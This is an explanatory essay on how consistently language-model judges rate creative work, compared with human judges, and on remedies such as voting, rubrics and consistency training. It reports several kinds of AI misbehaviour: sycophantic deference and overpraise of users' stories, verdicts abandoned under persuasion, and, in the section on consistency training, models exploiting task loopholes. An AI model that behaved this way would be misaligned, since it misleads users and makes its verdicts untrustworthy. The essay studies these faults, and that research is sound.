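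Repeated runs of one model should be compared with one person judging the same work twice, and two different models with two different people. Comparing repeated runs of one model with different people makes the model look relatively more consistent, because differences in personal taste then count as inconsistency, even though each person may be quite consistent. *APRES* did this when it compared two runs of one model with two human committees.

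Yagubyan makes one direct comparison between the agreement of models with each other and the agreement of people with each other. The two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.51, which is within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that an earlier survey found between people on subjective tasks. Yagubyan also cites a figure of about 20% disagreement between human evaluators as context for the inconsistency of models. That figure and the 13.6% flip rate don't show that models are steadier than people, because the human figure compares different people, while the flip rate compares one model with itself.

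### Three glasses from one bottle

A reliable test of one person's consistency requires that the person not know when an item is repeated. This is hard with a story or a painting, but easy with wine. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted a series of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle.

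Only about 10% of the judges consistently put identical samples of a wine in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked.

A follow-up, *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, turned the idea into a test that judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines. The test accounts for the chance of passing by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine trade.

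Hodgson's design is the closest human equivalent to asking a model the same question in fresh conversations, but it is probably a harsh test. Tasters get tired, and each sample follows a different wine, so the order of tasting may cause some of the variation. A reader who is unsure about a story can also reread it.

### Looking at the same pictures again

People seem much more consistent when they rate pictures. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 photographs from 1 to 7, then rate them all again in the same session. The first ratings predicted 81% of the variance in the second, a correlation of about 0.9.

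The participants might simply have remembered their first answers. To check, Pombo and colleagues gave every photograph a short name, such as Liv or Fred, and in another round asked for the rating with only the name on the screen. They then treated a repeated rating as a combination of two sources, memory and a fresh look, and subtracted the contribution of memory:

1/σ²(fresh look) = 1/σ²(repeat) − 1/σ²(memory)

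Here each σ is the standard deviation of the difference from the first rating. It was 0.91 points for the repeated ratings and 2.23 for the ratings from memory, which gives an estimate of 1.00 for ratings made without memory of the first. By this estimate, memory made people look only about 10% more consistent than they were.

The true effect may be larger, because seeing a photograph again is a better reminder of an earlier rating than reading "Fred". The number of items matters too. Pombo and colleagues found that memory was a serious problem when people rated a single image repeatedly, and became a minor one only with nine or more images. A friend whom the writer asks twice about S and T is much closer to the single-image case.

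People's agreement with their own earlier ratings falls over longer intervals. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) cites a correlation of 0.74 for ratings of attractive faces a week apart, and 0.6 to 0.7 for preferences among geometric shapes over about five months. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, 25 people watched short films twice and rated their enjoyment from moment to moment. Ratings from the two viewings correlated at 0.65 for dance and 0.69 for landscapes.

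Pugach and colleagues asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank sets of eight paintings or photographs by preference, then rank them again two weeks later. Undergraduates were the most consistent group, but even they moved each picture by an average of 1.07 places. The oldest group, with an average age of 74, moved each one by 1.69 places, and children under seven by 2.06. Random ordering would give an average of 2.63. The undergraduates recognised 94% of the pictures in a memory test just before the second ranking, so recognising a picture doesn't guarantee the same opinion of it.

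*Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* reports a much higher correlation, 0.92, between people's ratings of paintings before and after a round of comparisons. But this correlation is between the group's average ratings, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual answers, as it did with Cronbach's alpha. People also liked the paintings more the second time, possibly because the paintings had become familiar. A model asked again in a fresh conversation can't change in this way.

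### Two committees for one paper

The best evidence on disagreement between expert judges comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analyse the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The 2021 committees didn't know about the experiment.

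| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 882 papers from 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. Most papers were rejected by both committees, so the committees could agree on about three quarters of all papers and still disagree about half of the accepted ones. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.31 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021.

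Some of these papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a borderline rejection and a borderline acceptance as consistent, disagreement in 2021 fell to 16.0%. Agreement was much lower on the top papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

A committee averages at least three reviewers, so two individual reviewers must agree even less. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

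score = quality all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variance was 1.28 for opinion that reviewers share, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for opinion that they don't share. Once leniency is removed, about half of the remaining variance is therefore unshared opinion. Cortes and Lawrence take this to predict a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50 between committees, close to the observed 0.55. But 0.50 is the predicted correlation between two single reviewers. Averages of three reviewers should correlate at (3 × 0.50)/(1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75, by the formula that links one session to Cronbach's alpha.

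Working backwards from 0.55 gives a correlation of about 0.29 between single reviewers on different committees. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers of the same copy discuss it, which would pull their scores together and make the shared part look larger than it is. Either way, one reviewer's score is a weak predictor of the score a reviewer on the other committee would give.

Like Hodgson's tasters, the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting bad work than at ranking good work. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the reviewers' scores and later citations among papers accepted in 2014, but they did find one among rejected papers that came out elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure of merit, but the pattern fits the near-random choice of papers for special presentation in 2021.

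*Do experts and laypersons differ?* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023) reports that the preferences of juries and audiences matched only 38% of the time across 370 editions of classical music competitions. This again measures disagreement between different judges, so it can't excuse a model for contradicting itself.

### The pianist who plays on the first night

Human verdicts also depend on order. Twelve finalists play in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, two each evening for six evenings, in an order drawn by lot. *Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) summarises the results of 11 competitions between 1952 and 1991. If order had no effect, about a third of each evening's pianists would finish in the top four. Only 18% of the pianists who played on the first evening did, compared with 50% on the fifth. The share was 24% over the first three evenings and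 42% over the last three.

These figures may understate the effect. The pianists play in the same order from the opening round onward, so if playing early is a handicap throughout, the early players who reach the final are likely to be slightly stronger than the rest. Ginsburgh and Weyers go too far, though, when they describe the finalists as randomly ranked. Playing order affected pianists' chances, but many who played on the early evenings still finished near the top.

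*Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) extended the analysis to piano and violin finals from 1956 to 1999. Musicians who played later in the week or later in the evening did better. An earlier study that Ginsburgh and Weyers cite found a much weaker effect for violinists. The consequences last, since *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours) notes that pianists with high scores go on to greater success.

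Jurors have to enter their grades each evening and can't change them after hearing the others, so they may hold back high marks early in the week. Every finalist also plays the same newly written piece. According to *Performance Order and Repertoire in Competitions*, a musician's blog post, the researchers who first found the effect suggested that the jury comes to like this piece more as the week goes on. Drawing lots gives everyone the same chance of a good slot, but *Save the last dance for me* points out that it doesn't remove the effect of the slot. The writer can paste in T before S, but a jury can't hear the week again in reverse order.

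### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be unaware of what they chose. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in 2005 with pairs of photographs of faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. In some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only about one swap in eight at the time. When they missed it, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

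So a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a person reached a verdict, just as it was for the models whose reasons changed with the labels on Queneau's stories. But choice blindness doesn't show that people's preferences are unstable, because the participants weren't choosing again. They had also spent only seconds looking at two similar faces. A critic who had spent a week on a novel would presumably notice if someone handed her a review with the opposite verdict and said it was hers.

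The writer could try something similar by editing a conversation so that the assistant appears to have chosen T, then asking it why. If the assistant defends T, the comparison with people is only partial, because Johansson and Hall's participants had a memory of their real choice and failed to use it, while the assistant has no record except the transcript.

### Where the defence holds and where it fails

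When asked to repeat a judgement, the strongest current models look at least as consistent as people. Pombo and colleagues' participants had a typical error of about 0.64 points per rating (0.91/√2), or 11% of the length of the scale, while GPT-6 Astra's repeated scores for pixel art varied by about 2% of the length of their scale. The size of this gap means little, because the tasks were different and the model had written criteria while the people were reporting a feeling. Older models often did worse than people. Four of Otsuka's six model critics had correlations between sessions below the 0.6 to 0.9 typical of the human studies, though similar stories are harder to rank consistently than a varied set of photographs.

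Different models also seem to agree on which works are better at least as much as different people do. They agree much less on how good a work must be to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 disagreed on 52% of Guo's papers, about twice the rate for the NeurIPS committees, entirely because the newer version was stricter. The human committees accepted nearly equal numbers of papers (206 and 195), partly because senior chairs calibrate decisions across the conference. If Guo had given both models the same acceptance quota, they would have disagreed less, perhaps no more than the committees did. But a writer who asks an assistant whether her story is good enough gets a verdict without that calibration.

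Order affects the verdicts of both people and models, but its effect on some models has no counterpart in the human results. The piano jury, whose verdicts varied with order, had to compare performances days apart. When people compare two pieces of writing on a screen, No More Marking's records show almost no preference for either side. In contrast, when order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's choice between two summaries, the model almost always favoured the second. Labels also affect both people and models. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, they shifted people's choices by 13.7 points and the older models' choices by 2.5 times as much. There is no fair comparison yet for rewording, because Moore and colleagues' measure favours the models.

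A critic also remembers her past verdicts, and readers expect her to keep to them or give a reason for changing. This makes human retest scores higher than they would be in a blind test, so Hodgson's wine judges, who were tested blind, are the fairer comparison for measuring how noisy a judgment is. But readers who want a critic to stand by what she said rely partly on her memory, which a model that starts afresh can't offer.

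Disagreement between people has one advantage that a more consistent model would remove. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if judges are going to make mistakes, varied mistakes may be better than uniform ones, which would exclude the same kind of paper every time. If the writer sends S to ten magazines, ten editors with different tastes give her ten fairly separate chances. If all ten rely on the same assistant, and it rates restrained endings poorly, she may be rejected ten times for the same reason.

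## Making verdicts steadier, and what that does not fix

When the writer shuffles the order of her stories, her assistant chooses S in about 65% of runs. Several remedies would make its verdict more consistent. Some would take her a minute, while others are available only to people who can modify or train the model. Each reduces only some sources of change, and the strongest can also stop a model from changing its verdict when it should.

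### Lower temperature

Lowering the temperature reduces variation from sampling. Norman and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the replies equally well at all three temperatures, but the replies were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels.

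Lowering the temperature doesn't stop the order of the answers from affecting the verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, judging every pair in both orders. The share of pairs whose verdict changed when the order was swapped hardly varied with temperature. Most of the leading models also no longer accept a temperature setting.

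### Several runs and a vote

The writer can instead ask 11 times and take the majority verdict. If each run independently chooses S with probability 0.65, the chance that S wins the vote is

P(S wins) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, or about 85%

The verdict now looks much firmer, but the assistant still chooses S in only 65% of runs. If the writer keeps only the winner, she loses the tally that shows the choice was close.

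A vote also strengthens any bias the runs share. The assistant chose S in 85% of runs when S came first and in 45% when T came first. The table shows how often S would win votes of different sizes if those rates were exact.

| Runs in the vote | Order shuffled | S always first | T always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 85% | 45% |
| 11 | 85% | 99.7% | 37% |
| 101 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 16% |

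With enough votes, the assistant would almost always choose S in one order and usually choose T in the other. Wording can have a similar effect. Yagubyan gave two judges ten tasks under two prompts with the same meaning, running each prompt 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of task and judge, although some of these differences could be due to chance if the tasks were close.

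Voting does little for accuracy, because a judge that gets a question wrong once will usually get it wrong again. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly the errors of repeated votes go together across a set of questions. The correlation, ρ, was 0.94–0.97 for one family of models and 0.66–0.71 for another. To predict a majority's accuracy, they give each question its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters

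α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

where p is the accuracy of a single vote. If p is 70%, three votes with independent errors would raise accuracy to 78%. With ρ at 0.9, it stays at 70%. This model predicted the observed accuracy to within two percentage points, while assuming independence typically missed by eight or nine.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Panels can still improve consistency, by up to 15% in Feng and colleagues' tests.

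*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that recent OpenAI and Google models graded so consistently, whether correctly or not, that voting across repeated gradings helped little. For fiction, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) averages seven judgments in its creative-writing comparisons, but warns that averaging can't resolve cases where the texts have no well-defined order of quality.

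### Both orders, and no author

Showing the two items in each order equally often cancels position bias in the overall tally, and this is necessary even with capable judges. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 32.0% of the weakest judge's verdicts changed when the order was swapped, compared with 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges.

Leaving out who wrote the text is just as easy and removes the effect of the label, as long as the model doesn't recognise the text. The writer also shouldn't say that the stories are hers or which one she prefers.

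### A written rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points for each. It reduces the effect of wording by defining "better". It can also make comparisons more coherent, because a model without a rubric may apply different standards to different pairs, which Feng and colleagues call situational preference. When they had judges write a rubric first, verdicts that changed when the two items swapped places fell by 16.1%, and departures from a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. The first figure appears to be a relative reduction. If so, a judge that changed its verdict on 25% of pairs would still change it on 21%.

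Language models can repeat their verdicts almost perfectly when the questions are narrow. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times against small, self-contained criteria. It gave the same grade all five times on 99.2% of 510 items. A writer could get similar consistency by asking a model whether the narrator contradicts herself, but probably not by asking whether the ending is moving.

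The criteria also have to be the right ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the accuracy of judgments by an average of 27% on 1,147 hard comparisons. It also warns that a poor rubric can be worse than none. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature gave AI essays higher total scores than school pupils' essays, but the paper cautions that the totals show what the rubric rewarded, not necessarily better writing in every respect. If the writer's rubric has no points for humour, T's jokes won't count in any run.

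### Reasoning before answering

One might expect a model that thinks before it answers to be more consistent, but on questions of opinion the opposite often happens. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, asked ten models about 20 subjects, from free speech to lifestyle preferences. The models answered directly, after reasoning, or after reviewing their first reasoning, five times each way. Kour and colleagues placed the answers on a scale from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.5, and calculated

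reliability = 1 − average difference between two runs / 2

Reliability fell with reasoning in nine of the ten models. The average across models was 0.92 for direct answers, 0.90 after reasoning and 0.88 after review. Two runs therefore differed by about a third of a step on average when models answered directly, and by nearly half a step after they reviewed their reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.99 to 0.96 and then 0.93. Kour and colleagues think reliability probably fell because reasoning takes a different path each time and raises conflicting considerations.

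Review made answers to different questions on the same subject agree more in nine of the ten models. The two models that improved most were also the two whose answers became most moderate, so part of the improvement may come from taking weaker positions. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) identifies a related danger in asking a model what its answers under many different framings have in common. With too many framings, the answers may have nothing of substance in common. A writer comparing two stories could then get a perfectly stable but uninformative verdict that both have their strengths.

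Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found much the same with personality questionnaires (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026). Their test, PERSIST, put 71 statements to models of many sizes in 250 random orders. Larger models were more consistent, but answers from models with more than 400 billion parameters still had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Reasoning generally increased the variation, even though most models whose confidence the team could measure became more confident in each answer. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the four largest models more consistent and the smaller ones much less consistent.

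The figures from Tosato and colleagues don't support their broad suggestion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. A model that gives a 4 in nine runs and a 5 in the tenth already has a standard deviation of 0.3. In the questionnaires, models also describe themselves, with no text to check the answers against, so the results may not apply to verdicts on a story.

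Reasoning may still reduce the effect of order. Won and colleagues saw fewer locked answers with reasoning enabled, and Feng and colleagues found that deeper reasoning made judges slightly more consistent. A model can attend more closely to the stories and still weigh them differently each time. The writer would then need more runs to find its usual verdict.

### Prompts and steering against sycophancy

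A developer can instruct a model not to defer to the user or, if the model is open, use activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. Shapira and colleagues tested both methods on factual questions and found that they also made models less willing to accept information from reliable sources. Even instructions that mentioned only the user made models less likely to follow an expert or a textbook. The more a remedy reduced deference to users, the more it reduced acceptance of good sources (the correlation was 0.87 for leading models and 0.90 for open ones).

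Shapira and colleagues then looked for a cause inside two small open models. They used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. The models deferred to users less and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer justified corrections. When the team used examples of reliable sources to choose the weights instead, about a third were the same.

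These remedies may not help with flattery. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism causes models to overpraise a user's work. An assistant could therefore learn to resist false claims about chemistry and still overpraise users' stories.

### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training changes the model itself. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions at Google DeepMind. Both start with a plain question and a copy that adds an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" One version trains the model to give its original reply when the cue is present, and the other trains its internal activity to stay the same. *Position* (2026) argues for using such training more widely, so that models ignore rewordings and irrelevant facts about the user but still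 respond to legitimate context.

With the first version, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 89.2% of questions, up from 86.0%. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, had more room to improve and went from 67.8% to 79.5%. The second version did about as well on Gemma but made almost no difference to Gemini.

The method relies on the model's original answer being good. If an assistant prefers S because it is longer, training it to give the same answer whoever wrote S will preserve that preference. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this danger by teaching open models bad habits and then applying seven kinds of consistency training. The version that works on internal activity reduced the exploitation of loopholes in tasks by 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. They attribute this to the loophole tricks varying a lot,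 while the sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise that survived the training. The risk is probably smaller in ordinary assistants. Across the methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in a model trained only to continue text, but hardly changed in its instruction-tuned counterpart.

A trained model may also ignore cues that would help it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on two small models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the effect of both kinds of cue by about the same amount. It also worked mainly when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in training. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than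 a tenth of its harmful effect.

This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it may seem, because the cues were assertions without reasons. A careful judge might fairly give little weight to any of them, including the correct ones. To test whether a model resists good reasons, the cues would have to include good reasons.

### Telling steadiness from rigidity

A tester who makes only irrelevant changes can't tell a steady judge from a rigid one. Suppose a developer tries two remedies on an assistant and measures how often it reverses its verdict after an objection. These figures are invented.

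| | After a sound objection | After an unsound objection |
|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 80% | 60% |
| First remedy | 30% | 10% |
| Second remedy | 75% | 10% |

The remedies would score equally on a test with only unsound objections. But the first has mostly made the assistant less responsive to objections of any kind, while the second has made it better at telling sound objections from unsound ones. Gupta and colleagues count a remedy as selective if it reduces the influence of wrong cues by at least five percentage points and that of correct cues by no more than half as much. The first remedy fails because it reduces both by 50 points, while the second passes because it reduces the influence of wrong cues by 50 points and that of correct cues by 5.

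The writer could apply the same idea by planting a serious contradiction in a copy of S. In fresh conversations, she would ask the assistant to compare either the original or the altered copy with T, objecting each time, in the same words, that the narrator contradicts herself on the second page. The objection is true only of the altered copy. A steady assistant should choose that copy much less often than the original. A rigid one will choose both about equally often, and one that simply defers to her will reject both. She also needs to run the comparisons without the objection, because a careful assistant may notice the contradiction unprompted.

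A true objection doesn't always justify a new verdict, since a story with one contradiction can still be the better of the two. The writer could vary how serious the flaw is, from a misspelt name to a missing ending, and separately vary how strongly she insists on it. S's share of the wins should fall as the flaw gets worse and stay about the same as she becomes more insistent. With about 60 runs in each condition, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 30%. She should put the objection before the stories in half the runs and after them in the rest, because a remedy that works in one position may fail in the other.

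## Deciding whether a verdict may be presented as the assistant's opinion

If an assistant tells the writer "I think S is better", she will expect it to give the same answer tomorrow and to have reasons that come from the stories. If either expectation is wrong, the assistant has misled her, even if S is the better story.

### What makes an opinion considered

The philosopher John Rawls made the term "considered judgment" familiar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used it for the moral judgments that a theory of justice should have to fit. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer, which left those made in conditions that favour good judgment. Rawls expected people to revise even these, adjusting their judgments and principles to each other until the two fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

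Much of this applies to fiction too. An assistant that praises S because the writer is proud of it resembles a judge who stands to gain, and one whose verdicts split 55–45 across runs resembles a judge who hesitates. Requiring openness to revision excludes an assistant that keeps its verdict whatever anyone points out. In a 1951 paper, Rawls also required evidence that other competent judges had reached the same judgment in similar cases. That is too strict for stories, since careful readers often disagree about them.

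Dispositional accounts of belief address what it takes to have a judgment at all, whereas Rawls was sorting judgments that people already have. On these accounts, believing that story S is better than story T means being disposed to do what such a believer typically does, such as saying so when asked, sending S when the magazine will take only one story, and being surprised if a good editor prefers T. Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the favourite-animal experiment, defends a version in which someone can have some of these dispositions and lack others, so there may be no plain yes or no answer to whether they believe it. If a model repeats its verdict when asked again but changes it when the stories are presented in a different order, that looks like one of these in-between cases.

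Schwitzgebel's version also counts dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, and a model may not have conscious experiences. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, avoids that problem by attributing "quasi-beliefs" to models, which may or may not be real beliefs. The same approach works for opinions, because the writer's expectations about tomorrow's answer don't depend on whether the assistant is conscious.

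### The case that there is no opinion to report

If irrelevant features of a question decide the answer, the answer is arguably a product of the question. Khan and colleagues have evidence for this view besides the effects of changing the scale. When their models gave reasons before rating the cover letters, the ratings shifted significantly for three of the six cultural contrasts. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also made a significant difference for three of the six. The first result is weaker evidence, because thinking through one's reasons is a legitimate way to change one's mind.

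Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that many preferences disappear when models don't have to choose. They asked 24 models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, but also allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Those two answers made up 48% to 100% of replies, depending on the model.

Even a stable verdict might not be a judgment. In Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, six models and groups of people, including experts, rated the credibility of hundreds of news sites. The models' ratings resembled the experts', but the researchers conclude that the models relied on keywords and other signals associated with reputation instead of reading critically as a person would.

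The view that models have no opinion to report fits close comparisons and abstract conflicts of values far better than it fits comparisons with a clear winner. When Mahajan and colleagues dropped the comparisons on which a model had stayed neutral, its remaining preferences predicted its choices in concrete dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, but few decisive choices were left to rank. GPT-6 Astra's scores for pixel art also put two pictures in the same order almost every time when the gap between them was wide.

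The Sapienza result raises the separate problem of what a verdict is based on. An unpublished story has no reputation to influence a model's verdict, but the verdict could still depend on surface features, such as long sentences, that often go with admired prose. This can be tested by deliberately damaging the text to see whether the verdict changes, and by checking each stated reason against the text.

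### The case that the opinion is a spread of answers

One could instead treat the assistant's whole pattern of answers as its opinion. If S wins 65% of runs both this week and next, something about the assistant has stayed the same. Chawla and colleagues' evidence that some models use several rankings fits this view, as does the ordinary experience of being in two minds.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests that a model's verdicts vary between runs on some questions and are stable on the rest. It found a roughly 40-fold difference in how often two runs of the same judge disagreed, from 0.13–0.24% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Almost all of the difference came from the number of items on which a judge's verdict varied at all. On those items, two runs disagreed 34–40% of the time for every judge. Dividing the overall disagreement rate by the rate on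 those items implies that Sonnet's verdicts varied on between an eighth and just under a third of items, and Haiku's on fewer than one in a hundred.

A tight spread isn't enough, because a model's verdict can still depend on the order of the options. Haiku's verdicts had a tight spread, but when order affected its answer in *BayesJudge*, it almost always favoured the second summary. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), repeating a comparison changed none of 100 verdicts for each of four small judges, while swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47.

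The spread also depends on the conditions, since S's share was 85% when it came first and 30% when the writer said that an AI wrote it. Averaging over both orders with no author given gives the fairest single figure, but it hides a position lock. There are also no reasons behind the spread itself, since each run praised the story it chose. "I choose S about two times in three" can be a true and useful statement about the assistant without being an opinion about the stories.

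### The case that the opinion belongs to one conversation

Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) likewise treats the characters that users talk to as products of the conversation, and compares them to the characters that two people sustain in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. On this view, 40 fresh conversations contain 40 speakers, so if 26 prefer S and 14 prefer T, no speaker has contradicted itself.

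Schwitzgebel's reply, as with the favourite animals, is that an accurate speaker would have mentioned this, and none did. The opinion also may not last as long as the conversation. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine models judge borderline cases, such as whether a reply was safe or whether an AI system wrote a text, and then challenged each verdict for ten turns. When another model adapted its arguments to the conversation, the judges changed between 62% and 91% of their verdicts on average, depending on the task. The highest figure was for spotting AI-written text, which is probably the closest of these tasks to literary judgment because the judge has to rely on style.

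Repeating a question reveals little about whether a verdict may be presented as the assistant's opinion. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed only 2% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the question or made trivial changes to it, the lowest rate of the nine models, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

People also change their minds during conversations, and they should if the arguments are good. But in cases with correct answers, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pressure were away from the correct answer, as were 70% of the changes with the adaptive persuader. Many speakers of the kind Chalmers describes would therefore abandon a sound opinion before the conversation ended.

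Chalmers may still be right about what the writer is talking to, but that wouldn't help her decide which story to send, because she can't tell whether she has reached one of the 26 speakers or one of the 14. On his account, the assistant can make at most a qualified statement, such as "In this conversation, I prefer S."

### The case that a stable disposition to choose is enough

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, without asking what led to the choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, apply this approach to 20 models. Each model chose between two questions to answer or two work tasks to do, and then had to start on the one it chose. The models had clear preferences. For instance, they tended to prefer explaining a concept to recommending a product.

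Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more coherent. They measured how often a model's choices among three options formed a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of loops was −0.67. If that trend continues, the instability found in older models will matter less.

Part of the trend comes from position bias, however. Wang and colleagues estimated it by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry method:

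P(first option wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(g + α)/400))

Here g is the first option's rating minus the second's, and α is the bonus for coming first. Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 on the work tasks, which gives odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally attractive tasks. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a bias of 200 points or more in either direction, the correlation for the questions weakened to −0.60, and for the work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. They prefer the full results because a loop is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but if newer models form fewer loops mainly because they have less position bias, the trend doesn't show that their preferences have become firmer.

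In the same units, the writer's assistant prefers S by 133 points and adds 168 points to whichever story comes first. It would have passed the 200-point cut-off, even though a story gains more from coming first than from being S.

Judging a story also differs from choosing a task, because saying that story S is better than story T makes a claim about the stories, whereas preferring questions about octopuses to questions about mortgages needs no justification. A considered opinion about a work therefore requires more than a stable disposition. The disposition also has to depend on the work, so that it stays the same when irrelevant things change but changes when the work gets worse, and the stated reasons have to be true of the text. These conditions can be tested without settling what kind of entity the speaker is.

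### Can a model say how firm its verdict is?

It would save the writer a great deal of trouble if she could simply ask the assistant how sure it is. Researchers study this by comparing how certain an answer sounds with how often the model repeats it. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced a measure that later work, including *MetaFaith* (2025), adopted:

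faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The average is over the claims in a reply. Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. Researchers usually estimate confidence by sampling more replies and counting the share that don't contradict the claim. If the assistant says flatly that S is better (decisiveness 1) and 65% of the sampled replies agree, the claim scores 0.65. If it says that S may be slightly better, readers rate that wording at 0.6, and agreement is still 65%, the claim scores 0.95.

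Researchers average the results evenly over all levels of confidence so that a model can't score well merely because it is usually confident. A model that always sounded certain would then score 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for the best current models.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that hadn't been trained to reason before answering. They found that this training alone didn't bring the models' wording closer to their confidence, and that prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly didn't help reasoning models. They tested open models, several of them small, and their methods of estimating confidence often disagreed about the same text.

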